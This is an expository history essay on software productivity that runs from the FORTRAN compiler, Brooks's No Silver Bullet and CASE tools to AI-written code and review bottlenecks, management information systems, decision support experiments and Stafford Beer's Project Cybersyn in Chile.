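The task was narrow. A compiler does not have to decide whether a formula is the right one for designing a jet engine, only to produce instructions that compute it. The language was precise, so a statement had one meaning, and the compiler could reject a line that broke the rules and print a remark about the kind of error. (The remarks were not always helpful. Newcomers at General Motors could not understand why the compiler described a missing bracket as a "nonzero level reduction".)

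Users could also test the output by running the program on a case whose answer they knew. A sceptic could read the machine instructions, which Ryckman recalled was "great sport" in the early days.

One correction to the compiler could fix an error for everyone. For months after IBM distributed it in April 1957, users all over the country reported problems by telegram, letter and phone. Hal Stern passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler, then sent the correction to every installation on punched cards. A handful of people therefore maintained the compiler for all its users. Because those users ran it on different programs, they were also testing it for each other.

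Programmers soon stopped reading the machine instructions and became dependent on compilers. This dependence has been fairly safe. A programmer who doubts a result can work out from the FORTRAN what it should have been. People also keep and change the FORTRAN, then regenerate the machine instructions from it.

### Larger programs and the "software crisis"

The savings at General Motors did not reduce its programmers' work. Ryckman said the savings "had less meaning" in practice, because programs became larger and more complex and a direct comparison was no longer possible. Engineers who had never programmed also learned FORTRAN. Ryckman estimated that the computer's workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only the full-time programmers had written programs for it, using assembly language.

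This was extra programming that FORTRAN led people to do, and they wanted to do it. One group at IBM was writing a program to prove geometry theorems and expected it to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Backus reported that some people on projects of this kind thought the work would have been virtually impossible without FORTRAN.

In October 1968, more than fifty specialists met in Garmisch, Germany, at a conference sponsored by NATO's science committee, to discuss how software had changed. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records their discussions. A European manufacturer typically had fewer than 50 programmers in 1958 and probably 1,000 to 2,000 ten years later. IBM's operating system OS/360 had reportedly taken at least 5,000 person-years. Edward David of Bell Labs said that estimates of effort were usually within 10 to 30 percent for software similar to earlier work,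 but too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 for software that involved new ideas.

Easier programming does not fully explain the burden of software. IBM wrote OS/360 mostly in assembly language, and computers had become much faster and were doing new kinds of work. But tools for programmers were a good part of the burden. An assembler and two compilers accounted for almost a third of the about 398,500 statements in an early version of OS/360.

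Several people at Garmisch objected to the gloom. One, who worked with fourteen large installations running OS/360, said people were getting their work done at a much lower cost than ever before. Another said 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. The trouble was with very large systems, and nobody thought payroll programs were in crisis. *Dijkstra's Crisis* (Haigh, 2010) questions the usual story of a whole profession suddenly discovering its failure, and traces much of the conference's later fame to Dijkstra. Alexander Fraser made what may have been the most balanced remark at the meeting, that the field was making great progress but demands were growing a good deal faster.

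Alexander d'Agapeyeff, who ran a British software company, said that for large systems that people use while they are running, testing a change cost almost 100 times as much as making it. If that was even roughly right, a tool that let programmers write a change instantly would have saved only about 1 percent of the combined cost of making and testing it.

### Brooks and the limits of tools

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, turned this kind of arithmetic into a general argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones, where "accidental" means incidental rather than due to chance. The essential difficulty is working out the concepts: what data the program holds, what it does with them, and how hundreds of rules and special cases fit together. The accidental difficulty is expressing those concepts in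 a programming language and making them run on a particular machine. For a payroll program, deciding how overtime interacts with unpaid leave is essential, while remembering the language's punctuation rules is accidental.

If accidental work takes up a fraction a of the total, a tool that removes all of it makes programmers 1/(1 − a) times as productive. Removing half the total work doubles productivity, and removing three-quarters quadruples it. *No Silver Bullet* points out that a tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work is more than nine-tenths of the total. Brooks thought compilers and other tools had already brought it well below that. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

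Figures from the Garmisch conference fit his account. Bell Labs had written several programs for an electronic telephone exchange. From design through final testing, programmers averaged about 2,230 words of code per person-year on the project's compiler, but only 515, or about two per working day, on the software that handled the calls. At that rate, a faster way of writing code down would not have helped much.

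The computer scientist David Harel replied in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992) by imagining Brooks's essay written in 1952. A writer in 1952 could have dismissed each coming invention one by one, yet together they transformed programming over the next forty years. This is a good argument against predicting stagnation, which Brooks did not do. It is weaker against his actual claim, because accidental work was a much larger share of programming in 1952, so tools had more to remove.

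Brad Cox, a software designer, put Brooks's essay online with a preface disagreeing with its main conclusion. He thought the obstacle to reuse was commercial. Manufacturers can buy standard screws and motors because somebody makes money by selling them, but people can copy software parts for nothing. Cox wanted a market in which programmers earned a fee whenever someone used their component. Reuse did eventually spread, mostly through free components, and programmers now assemble much of a typical program from code that other people wrote. Brooks had also recommended buying software instead of building it. In *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Brian Randell, who co-edited the Garmisch report, says that packaged software has been very successful, while some large custom projects still have the problems of 1968.

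Brooks thought his prediction had held. In remarks from a 2007 panel, quoted in a Hacker News thread on *No Silver Bullet*, he said there had been no tenfold improvement by 1996 and doubted that any single technique had brought one since. He guessed that the most likely candidate was object-oriented programming, which groups data with the operations on it. There is no agreed measure of programmers' productivity, so neither side could settle the matter with data.

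Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which vendors sold heavily in the 1980s, were meant to help with the essential part of building software. An analyst drew diagrams of a firm's data and how it moved between processes. The tool stored every definition in a central repository, checked that the diagrams were consistent, and in some products generated code from them. It could flag a process that used a customer number no other process supplied, but it could not determine whether the firm should identify customers by number or whether the analyst had misunderstood the sales department.

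*How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) repeats an estimate that one year after their introduction, 70 percent of CASE tools were never used and only 5 percent were widely used. Users had to spend a lot of time learning a tool and its method of analysis before they saw any benefit. They also had to maintain the diagrams. When a programmer fixed an urgent fault directly in the code, the diagrams became misleading unless somebody updated them. Some parts of the tools did last, such as drawing a database's structure and generating its tables from the drawing, a task about as narrow and precise as a compiler's.

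### AI-written code

AI models now turn requests in ordinary English into programs, which is what promoters claimed for automatic programming in the 1950s. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, a firm that sells code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the share for the whole industry.

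AI tools lack most of the features that made compilers easy to trust. A request in English can have several meanings, and the same request can produce different programs on different days. Correcting a mistake in one of those programs doesn't fix anyone else's. People also keep the generated code, so they have to read it, change it and take responsibility for it, as they would with code left by a former colleague.

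AI models can help with more of the work than compilers could. They can suggest how to divide up a program, point out cases missing from a request, and write tests. Brooks counted much of this as essential work, so his argument does not limit what AI can do for programmers. The limit depends instead on how much of the design, the checking and the decisions about what to build people keep for themselves.

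Early trials of AI coding assistants gave conflicting results and are now out of date. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng and colleagues, 2023), programmers wrote a simple web server from scratch, and those who had GitHub Copilot finished in about 56 percent less time. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, got the opposite result in early 2025 from a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. On tasks where they could use AI, they took 19 percent longer. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

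METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown. After about a year of better tools, developers depended on AI enough to undermine the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial was missing tasks where AI might have helped most. METR therefore thought the real gain was probably larger.

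### Review as the bottleneck

Suppose a team has 400 hours a week, and each change to its program takes 8 hours to write and 2 hours to review. The team completes 40 changes a week and spends 80 hours reviewing them. AI then cuts the writing time to 1 hour, but reviewing takes 3 hours because the changes are longer and nobody on the team wrote them. The team now completes 100 changes a week and spends 300 hours reviewing them. Writing is eight times as fast, but output is only 2.5 times as high. Even if writing took no time, the team could complete at most 133 changes a week, because each would still take 3 hours to review.

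Measurements so far look like a milder version of this. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, compared teams in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), using data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21 percent more tasks and merged 98 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews. But their average pull request was 154 percent larger, review took 91 percent longer, and bugs per developer rose by 9 percent. The teams chose how much AI to use, so some of these differences may have other causes. Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (October 2026) reported that reviewing was the next bottleneck. Hale's *AI is helping coders save time*, published ten days later, added that faster coding was bad for reviewers.

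Counting pull requests can hide a fall in quality, a weakness programmers knew about in 1968. Fraser told the Garmisch conference that his group had once tracked progress by the number of subroutines that programmers had marked as tested. Productivity seemed to rise, but quality fell, and the group discovered this only much later.

DORA, a Google research programme, surveys software teams every year. In 2024, teams that used more AI released software slightly more slowly and had more trouble with their releases. In 2025, teams that used more AI released software faster, but their releases were still less stable. This suggests that teams had learned how to release AI-written code before they had learned how to check it, although a survey cannot establish the cause.

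Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, cites a 2025 report by the security firm Veracode in which AI-generated code passed security checks only 55 percent of the time. Veracode had given a range of AI models test tasks that offered a chance to make a known kind of security mistake. The title pairs this result with the share of Google's code that AI writes, but Veracode did not examine Google's code, which engineers review. The result still shows why AI-generated code needs review.

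One response is to have AI review code as well as write it. OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) by training a model to criticise code that another model had written. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review the code, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms. Each false alarm takes up a person's time, so a reviewer that finds more bugs can still give people more work.

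An AI code reviewer did its task at Beko, a Turkish appliance maker, but may also have given people more to do. *Automated Code Review in Practice* (Cihan and colleagues, 2025) studied the company's software teams after they introduced the tool. Developers resolved 73.8 percent of its comments, and most of those surveyed thought the code had improved a little. But the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The pattern varied between projects, and some of the extra time probably went into useful corrections. The study did not separate AI-written code from the rest, and newer models are better reviewers.

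By Google DeepMind's rough measure, about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory also said that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic, describing AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile fully, and the October one has the advantage of including numbers. But AI could be a major help to DeepMind's engineers even while they still steer or contribute to most code changes.

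## Management information systems and decision support

Many of the programs that companies paid for in the 1960s did office work. The most ambitious plan for them was the management information system (MIS), a single set of linked programs that would hold all of a company's data and give each manager the facts their job required. According to Haigh's history of how the idea spread, the phrase was first used publicly in 1959, at a small conference of the American Management Association.

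The main promoters of the management information system (MIS) called themselves "systems men". They were experts on forms and office procedures, most of whom worked in accounting, and they hoped that control of the computer would bring them closer to top management. Computer makers liked the plan too. Businesses were learning that replacing clerks with million-dollar machines and expensive programmers seldom saved money, but the benefits of an MIS would show up in the performance of the whole firm, where nobody could measure them. The head of MIS at General Electric argued that if cost savings could justify a system, "it isn't an MIS".

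### The information pyramid

Promoters drew the system as a pyramid. At the base, clerks would enter each transaction, such as an order or a worker's hours, and programs would print the invoices and pay cheques. In the middle, other programs would add up the same records into regular reports for day-to-day control and flag exceptions, such as a department that had overspent its budget. At the top, the computer would make some of the decisions that middle managers used to make and would model the firm's overall profitability. Executives would enter sales targets and economic forecasts, then ask what would happen if they raised a price, for example.

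Many large firms already had the base. An early business computer could hold only one simple program, a few totals and one record at a time, so a job such as payroll took perhaps ten or twenty separate runs. One run might read everybody's weekly pay from a tape, subtract union dues and write the results to another tape. The machines of the mid-1960s had large disks and could serve terminals, so a user could call up one record without waiting for the next run, which made the upper levels seem achievable.

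Haigh found no record of any major company building a total management information system (MIS) in the 1960s or even the 1970s. In 1966 the consultants Booz, Allen and Hamilton surveyed 33 manufacturers, all of which were working on objectives for a "total" system. None treated linking its programs as an immediate goal, and none planned to put a terminal in its boardroom. Managers could not list everything they needed to know, and any system that programmers built from their answers would have taken years and arrived out of date. The programs also shared files, so a small change in one file's format could stop many programs from working. Companies tended to add more printed statistics to the systems they already had and call the result an MIS.

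### Ackoff's attack

Russell Ackoff was a leading figure in operations research, which applies mathematics to practical decisions such as scheduling. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), he wrote that companies had put few management information systems into operation, and that most of those he had seen had fallen short of expectations or failed outright. He blamed five assumptions that their designers made.

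Ackoff thought managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information, which designers assumed was the main problem. He received an average of 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading a week, and the reading he had asked for was usually half as much again. At one company, a stock report of about 600 printed pages went round the managers' desks every day. Ackoff wanted designers to work on filtering and condensing information instead of building bigger data banks and better indexes. Simon argued much the same four years later.

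He and a few colleagues had tested how far documents could be shortened. A panel of experts picked four above-average and four below-average articles on operations research. Each article's author, who did not know about the experiment, wrote a 30-minute exam on the article. Experienced writers who had not seen the exams then cut each article to two-thirds and to one-third of its length, only by removing words, and wrote a brief abstract. Graduate students each read four articles, in a mix of versions, and took the exams. Two students read each version of each article.

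Ackoff reported that students who read a third of the text of a good article scored about as well as those who read all of it, but students who read only the abstract did worse. For below-average articles, those who read only the abstract did best.

He admitted that the sample was too small for general conclusions. With two readers for each of 32 versions, there were 64 exam papers, and each average he compared came from only eight of them, so "no significant difference" could hide a fairly large one. The exams covered what the authors thought important, but a manager may need a detail that the author thought minor. Skilled writers also did the condensing by hand, and a firm loses time if a writer spends a day shortening a report to save ten managers 20 minutes each.

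A later experiment gave mixed support for condensing data. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Information Overload in a Production Environment* (Chervany and Dickson, 1974), 22 graduate business students spent a weekend planning production in a computer simulation. Students who received the data as summary statistics made better decisions than those who received the same data in standard formats, but they took longer and were less confident.

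Designers also assumed that managers need the information they ask for. Ackoff thought that managers who do not understand what drives a result ask for everything to be safe, and that the designer, who understands even less, adds more. Market researchers at a large oil company once asked its marketing managers what determined a new service station's sales. The managers named almost 70 variables. The researchers added about half as many again, tested them all against the sales of existing stations, and built a forecasting equation from the roughly 35 that were statistically significant. An operations research team then made better forecasts with one variable, the flow of traffic past the station.

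The team then explained sales by how much time drivers thought they would lose by stopping, which also accounted for most of the other variables. With about a hundred candidate variables, about five would pass the usual significance test by chance, and an equation with 35 variables can easily fit chance patterns in the old data that do not recur at new stations. Ackoff concluded that people cannot know what information a decision requires until they have built and tested a model of it. He conceded that people cannot build adequate models of some decisions and must then guess what information is relevant.

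Ackoff disputed the assumption that good information leads to good decisions, arguing that many problems have too many possibilities for anyone to judge by intuition. His example was the chance that two people in a group of 25 share a birthday, which is about 57 percent. Most people guess far lower, even though they have all the information they need. Ackoff wanted to give managers decision rules for such problems, or feedback that would let them learn from their mistakes.

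Designers expected departments to coordinate better if they knew more about each other. Ackoff had seen a department store where knowing more did not improve coordination. The store judged its merchandising department, which set prices, by total sales, and its purchasing department by how quickly stock sold. Both departments had charts showing how many items customers would probably buy at each price, with optimistic and pessimistic limits.

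Suppose the store expects to sell 100 of an item at $10, or 130 at the optimistic limit (these numbers are invented). Merchandising asks for 130, because running out would hurt its sales. Purchasing knows that merchandising always orders optimistically, so it plans to buy only 100. When merchandising learns this, it raises the price until its optimistic estimate is 100, which lowers the expected sale to 77. Purchasing cuts its order to 77, merchandising raises the price again, and the next order is 59. If this had continued, the store would have ended up buying and selling nothing, but it avoided this by forbidding the two departments to communicate.

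Ackoff admitted that he had caricatured the case. The case is a better argument against how the store judged its departments than against communication between them, since two departments that shared responsibility for profit would have had good reason to compare plans. But a computer system that gives managers more information about each other does not change how their departments are judged.

### The stock-control system

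Ackoff's remaining case was about the belief that managers need to know only how to use a system, not how it works. The chairman of a medium-sized company asked Ackoff for advice about a large division. About a year earlier, the division had spent about $2 million on equipment for a computerised system to control production and stock. It now wanted to replace the equipment with a newly announced model that would cost several times as much, and had sent the chairman a long justification. He admitted that he was completely unable to judge it.

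The division briefed Ackoff in detail on the system, which was large but fairly simple. Every part had a maximum stock level and a lower level, the reorder point, at which the computer was to order more. The computer tracked the stock, placed the orders and printed numerous reports.

Ackoff asked whether the division had held many parts above their new maximum when the system started. It had, so he asked for a list of about 30 of them. He and the system's designer used old daily reports to begin plotting the first part's stock over time. The stock should have fallen past the maximum to the reorder point before the computer ordered more, but the computer had reordered as soon as the stock fell to the maximum. The designer was surprised and said that Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by sheer luck.

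They kept plotting and found that the stock of this part had never fallen far below the maximum, because the program was treating the maximum as the reorder point. It made the same mistake with more than half the parts on the list. For a part with a maximum of 1,000 and a reorder point of 200, a working system would hold roughly 600 on average, while this one would hold nearly 1,000.

Ackoff then asked about parts that the factory used only in pairs, such as matching nuts and bolts. For more than half of the pairs checked, the previous day's records showed very different numbers of the two parts leaving the store, and nobody could explain why.

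By the end of the day, rough calculations showed that the system was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. At that rate, the losses would equal the price of the system's equipment in little more than a year. Ackoff recommended redesigning the system as quickly as possible and postponing the purchase of the new equipment.

Ackoff is the only witness, and he did not name the company. But his tests are convincing because anyone with the daily reports could have repeated them. They also avoid the choice Rosenberg later thought users of large systems faced, between redoing a computer's work and accepting it uncritically. Ackoff picked facts that had to be true if the system was working, such as nuts leaving the store with their bolts, and looked them up without reading the program or recalculating its orders. The division's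 managers knew the parts far better than he did, but they felt incompetent to question a computer. Ackoff thought they would never have let a manual system get so far out of control.

He wanted managers to help design their systems and to compare results with predictions. One company he described already did some of this. It had a computer model for each of about 200 market areas, and each month the marketing managers tried out policies on the models until the forecasts satisfied them. If an area's results differed from the forecast by more than chance could explain, researchers looked for the reason and corrected the model if the change was permanent. This took considerable upkeep, but the company found out every month where its models were wrong.

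### The argument over public planning

The complaint that experts were selling systems to people who could not judge them soon extended to government. In *Information Systems and Public Planning*, Ida Hoos (1971), of the University of California at Berkeley, reviewed systems for welfare, criminal justice and land use. She accepted that planners needed organised information, but questioned whether more of it led to better plans, whether faster information made government more efficient, whether greater efficiency meant better service, and whether an "information expert" could design systems for any field. She also feared that data banks would destroy people's privacy.

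*Letters to the Editor* (Nelson, Hatheway and Hoos, 1972) continued the argument with some heat. Nelson worked for TRW, the contractor for a Californian land-use project that Hoos had criticised. He replied that an information system only supports the people who run welfare or the police, so it made no sense to blame the system for failing to solve their problems. He also objected that Hoos had confused information with paper. Engineers measure information by how far it narrows the possibilities, so an answer that reduces eight possible sites to two carries log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, whether it fills a line or 600 pages. But he conceded that most computer systems still produced bulky reports that people had to work through by hand before managers could use them.

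Hoos replied that she had criticised the experts for claiming they could solve such problems, not for failing to solve them. Hatheway, an official in Maine's health and welfare department, shared some of her worries. One was that people used information to defend positions they had already taken.

Nelson was right that a system should be judged by whether it helps people do their jobs, but he had no evidence that TRW's proposed system would improve officials' decisions. He pointed out that future users had sat on the steering committee and that more than 65 percent of those surveyed had returned the questionnaire. This suggests only that officials wanted better land records.

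### Structured and unstructured decisions

Gorry and Scott Morton, two researchers at MIT, offered a more constructive response in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). They tried to explain why fifteen years of business computing had done so little to change how managers made decisions. They borrowed Simon's division of problem solving into noticing a problem, inventing possible solutions and choosing among them. They called a decision structured if people could write rules for all three steps, semi-structured if for only one or two, and unstructured if for none. They combined this classification with the three levels of management defined by Robert Anthony of Harvard.

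| Level | Largely structured | Largely unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control: carrying out specific tasks | Entering orders, reordering stock | Assigning jobs to machines |
| Management control: using resources well | Comparing costs with the budget, short-term forecasts | Setting the budget |
| Strategic planning: choosing objectives | Locating factories, choosing a mix of tankers | Mergers, new products |

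Reordering stock shows what structure means. The stock falls to the reorder point, which signals the problem, and a formula then gives the cheapest order size:

Q = √(2DS/H)

Here D is the number of parts the firm uses in a year, S is the cost of placing an order and H is the cost of holding one part for a year. If D is 1,200, S is $50 and H is $3, the best order is 200 parts. Six orders a year cost $300, and holding an average of 100 parts costs another $300. Orders of 400 would raise the total from $600 to $750. Well-paid middle managers used to make this decision, but Gorry and Scott Morton wrote that for standard items the formula did better on average than most of them. The two writers did not expect such formulas to leave managers idle, since there were ten more problems for every one solved.

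Almost all MIS work had gone into structured operational control, while the decisions that mattered most to senior managers were largely unstructured. Gorry and Scott Morton thought these managers mostly needed better ways of using the information they already had. The managers' work also called for different information, much of it from outside the firm, broad and only roughly accurate. A five-year sales forecast, for example, could begin with a sample of invoices, which would cost less than adding up every one. This was a serious objection to the pyramid, because senior managers did not need a summary of the data clerks had entered at the base.

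### Testing decision support systems

Systems for these less structured decisions became known as decision support systems. They combine data, a model and an interface that lets the user change assumptions and see the results, but the user makes the decision. Affisco and Chanin (1990), in *The Impact of Decision Support Systems on the Effectiveness of Small Group Decisions*, tested one made of spreadsheets for a business game. A student playing the production manager entered figures from the game, either directly or by answering questions as if talking to an expert. The spreadsheet then calculated the raw materials needed and the costs of alternative production schedules.

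Promoters had expected decision support systems to improve decisions. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, reviewed the evidence and found mostly anecdotes and case studies, plus a few laboratory experiments with mixed results. In one experiment, 43 sales and marketing staff worked on a realistic marketing problem, and having a decision support system made no significant difference to their performance or confidence. In another, rules of thumb helped students plan their careers, but worked as well on paper as on a computer.

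Sharda and colleagues then ran a longer test, in which teams of three students managed imaginary companies for eight weeks. The teams with a decision support system earned significantly more. They took longer to decide at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. The teams with the system came from one section of the course and the teams without it from another, so other differences between the sections may have affected the result.

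Affisco and Chanin had tried to repeat this in another business game and found no benefit, but their teams had only 30 minutes at the computer per session. In their 1990 study, eight teams in one class got a smaller system and, this time, training in how to use it, while eight teams in another class were supposed to work without a computer. The system made no significant difference in the game's first year, but in the second year the teams that had it kept their manufacturing costs lower. Affisco and Chanin then discovered that two of the teams without the system had secretly built spreadsheets, while two teams with it had run it only to satisfy the instructor and made their decisions with pencil and paper. When they regrouped the teams by what they had actually done, the advantage in manufacturing costs was no longer significant, though the computer users still did better on a broader measure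 of earnings. Neither version of the result is very secure. The two classes may have differed in other ways, and regrouping the teams adds another bias, since keen students may be the ones who build spreadsheets.

Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, offered a likely reason for the weak results. They recorded people thinking aloud as they chose between alternatives, and those with a computer aid used no more information than those without one. Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, had already found that people tended to switch to whichever strategy the aid made easiest. Designers had assumed that users would put the effort they saved into deeper analysis, but users mostly settled for less work. Reducing effort is a benefit if the aim is to relieve overload, but the systems' promoters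 had promised better decisions.

### Ackoff's assumptions after fifty years

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, an essay that reuses Ackoff's title, Lyytinen and Grover (2017) argue that cheap storage and computing have changed much of his case. They estimate that the stock-control system's $2 million of equipment would now cost at most $2,000. Because firms can now keep everything and decide later what is relevant, Lyytinen and Grover think the main difficulty has moved from filtering information to discovering unexpected patterns in it. The supermarket chain Tesco, for example, kept a loss-making loaf of bread after finding that it attracted highly profitable customers.

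They still agree with Ackoff that information alone does not improve decisions. They are more hopeful than he was about sharing it between departments, because modern firms often judge people by processes that cut across departments, although conflicting goals remain.

Like Ackoff, Lyytinen and Grover rely mainly on examples, and their bread example does not refute his service station example. They acknowledge that a firm that searches more variables will find more coincidental patterns. Someone also has to review the discoveries, so cheap storage may have moved the overload to the analysts.

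Lyytinen and Grover disagree with Ackoff most clearly about whether managers must understand their systems, which they think is no longer possible. Heathrow Airport's system for coordinating flights makes hundreds of decisions in real time, and no manager could follow them all. They want managers to understand the business assumptions and judge the results. In practice, this is fairly close to what Ackoff did with his graph paper, since he found the fault by examining results. But he could recognise a bad result because he knew what a reorder point was for, and it is much harder to say which gate a delayed aircraft should have been given.

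### Routine work, models and executive reports

Routine processing has the best record of success. Computers calculated pay, printed invoices and, in American Airlines' SABRE system, let travel agents see and book available seats. But a 1963 McKinsey study found that two-thirds of large companies were failing to achieve the savings they had expected. In the 1990s, software packages that linked finance, staff records, sales and deliveries finally gave many firms a version of the company-wide system.

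Analytical models did well on narrow questions whose answers people could later check. The stock formula and the traffic model are examples. Lyytinen and Grover cite another, a contest in which a statistical model with six crude variables predicted US Supreme Court decisions far better than 87 law professors did. Such models can relieve managers of a decision altogether, but analysts must build them and notice when conditions change.

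Management information systems (MIS) did worst at executive reporting. By 1969 a McKinsey consultant, Ridley Rhind, was writing that the data firms collected for daily operations were of very little interest to top managers, even in summary. William Zani of Harvard thought the typical MIS just cluttered desks with expensive printouts. Companies later spent heavily on "data warehouses" that let managers search the records themselves.

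National statistics seemed to show that even the successes had achieved little. Brynjolfsson's *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993) noted that the computing power delivered in the American economy had grown more than a hundredfold since 1970, while productivity, especially in services, had apparently stagnated. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that services used computers most intensively and had the slowest productivity growth. The National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* (1994) cited an estimate that corporate data processing budgets had risen about 12 percent a year over a decade, while the resulting productivity gains averaged less than 2 percent a year.

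That last comparison sounds worse than it is. If a firm spends 2 percent of its costs on data processing, a 12 percent increase adds only 0.24 percent to its costs, and a 1 percent productivity gain would be worth about four times that. Statisticians also have trouble measuring the output of services. A bank that installs cash machines may serve people at midnight without appearing more productive. *Information Technology and Productivity* (1992) concluded that poor measurement was at least as likely as mismanagement to explain the missing gains.

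Economists later studied individual firms using larger datasets and found clear gains from spending on computers, though well-run firms may also have invested the most. American productivity growth also picked up in the second half of the 1990s. These findings are good evidence that computers were worth buying. They are much weaker evidence about information overload, because productivity figures compare output with labour and capital and do not measure how managers spend their time. A firm could have benefited greatly from its computers while still giving its managers a 600-page stock report every morning.

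## Feedback control of an economy: Stafford Beer and Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, the British management theorist, wanted managers to hear about a figure only when it had changed by more than chance could explain, rather than receive something like a 600-page stock report. He first used the method in steelworks between 1949 and 1953, without an electronic computer. Staff calculated indices of production on desk machines and plotted them on control charts, which showed at a glance whether a value was unusual. In 1971 Chile's government asked him to apply his ideas to much of the country's industry.

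Beer's field was management cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described cybernetics in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". Its basic mechanism is feedback, as in a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and turns the heating on or off. A factory is harder to control because it can go wrong in thousands of ways, while a thermostat measures only one number and has two responses.

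### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. His law of requisite variety is that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it must cancel.

Suppose a factory's coal delivery is zero to five truckloads short, and a ministry can send zero, one or two more. The table shows how many truckloads the factory still lacks afterwards. A negative number means it has coal to spare.

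| Truckloads short | Ministry sends 0 | Ministry sends 1 | Ministry sends 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The ministry can reduce the first three shortages to zero, but it can make the other three equal only by leaving each at 3, so there are always at least two different outcomes. In general, if a given response always gives different results for different disturbances, as in each column of the table, R responses to D disturbances leave at least D/R different outcomes, here 6/3 = 2. With three responses for six shortages, the ministry has to use at least one response for two or more of them, and those shortages will end at different levels. To reach zero every time, it would need six responses, from sending nothing to sending five truckloads.

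A sensible ministry would send two truckloads on every bad day, leaving the factory one, two or three truckloads short. That gives four outcomes instead of two, but the factory gets more coal. The law is about how steady a controller can keep a result, not how much each outcome matters.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version for variety measured in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

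V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here E stands for the outcomes, and K is the variety that a buffer absorbs before anyone has to respond. In the coal example, a heap of spare coal at the factory would be a buffer. Without one, log₂6 − log₂3 = 1 bit, or two outcomes.

Nobody can do this calculation for a national economy, because nobody can list all the disturbances that might hit it. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls such uses of the law "more art than science". For a government, the law is mostly a good reason to doubt that a few officials can direct thousands of factories in detail.

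Beer drew two remedies from it. Managers could reduce the variety that reached them, for example by filtering reports or letting factories solve their own problems, and they could increase the range of their own responses. He complained that institutions used computers to do the opposite, increasing the variety that reached managers and limiting the possible responses. The stock report that Ackoff objected to is an example of the first mistake. A program that gives a clerk fewer ways to help an unusual customer than the old paper forms did would be an example of the second.

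### The commission from Chile

The invitation came from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, Chile's state development corporation. President Salvador Allende, a socialist elected in 1970, was bringing industry into public ownership. Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries. Beer recalled in *Brain of the Firm* that many foreign managers had left, and that some had taken their records and order books with them.

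Beer arrived in Chile in November 1971 and within ten days had a plan and Allende's approval. He thought even rich countries ran their economies on figures about nine months old and spent heavily on forecasts just to estimate the present. He proposed that Chile collect figures from its factories every day.

Beer based his plan on his Viable System Model, which describes five functions that any lasting organisation needs. System One consists of the units that do the work, and System Two coordinates them. System Three manages them as a whole from day to day, System Four looks at the outside world and the future, and System Five sets policy. Each unit in System One has the same five functions, so the model applies at every level. In Chile the levels, from lowest to highest, were the plant, the enterprise, the sector, the branch of industry and the ministry. Each level was supposed to handle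 its own problems and pass up only those it could not solve.

### How a warning was meant to travel

Engineers visited each plant, drew a flow chart of its operations and chose about ten to twelve indicators, such as stocks of raw material or the output of a machine that might delay the rest. They also recorded absenteeism, which Beer considered the best available measure of discontent.

For every indicator, the engineers and the plant agreed on two fixed figures. Capability was what the plant could achieve under present conditions, and potentiality was what it could achieve if somebody removed the obstacles. The plant then reported the actual figure each day. If a plant made 60 tonnes of cloth, with a capability of 80 and a potentiality of 100, the computer calculated three ratios:

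productivity = actual / capability = 60/80 = 0.75
latency = capability / potentiality = 80/100 = 0.80
performance = productivity × latency = 0.60

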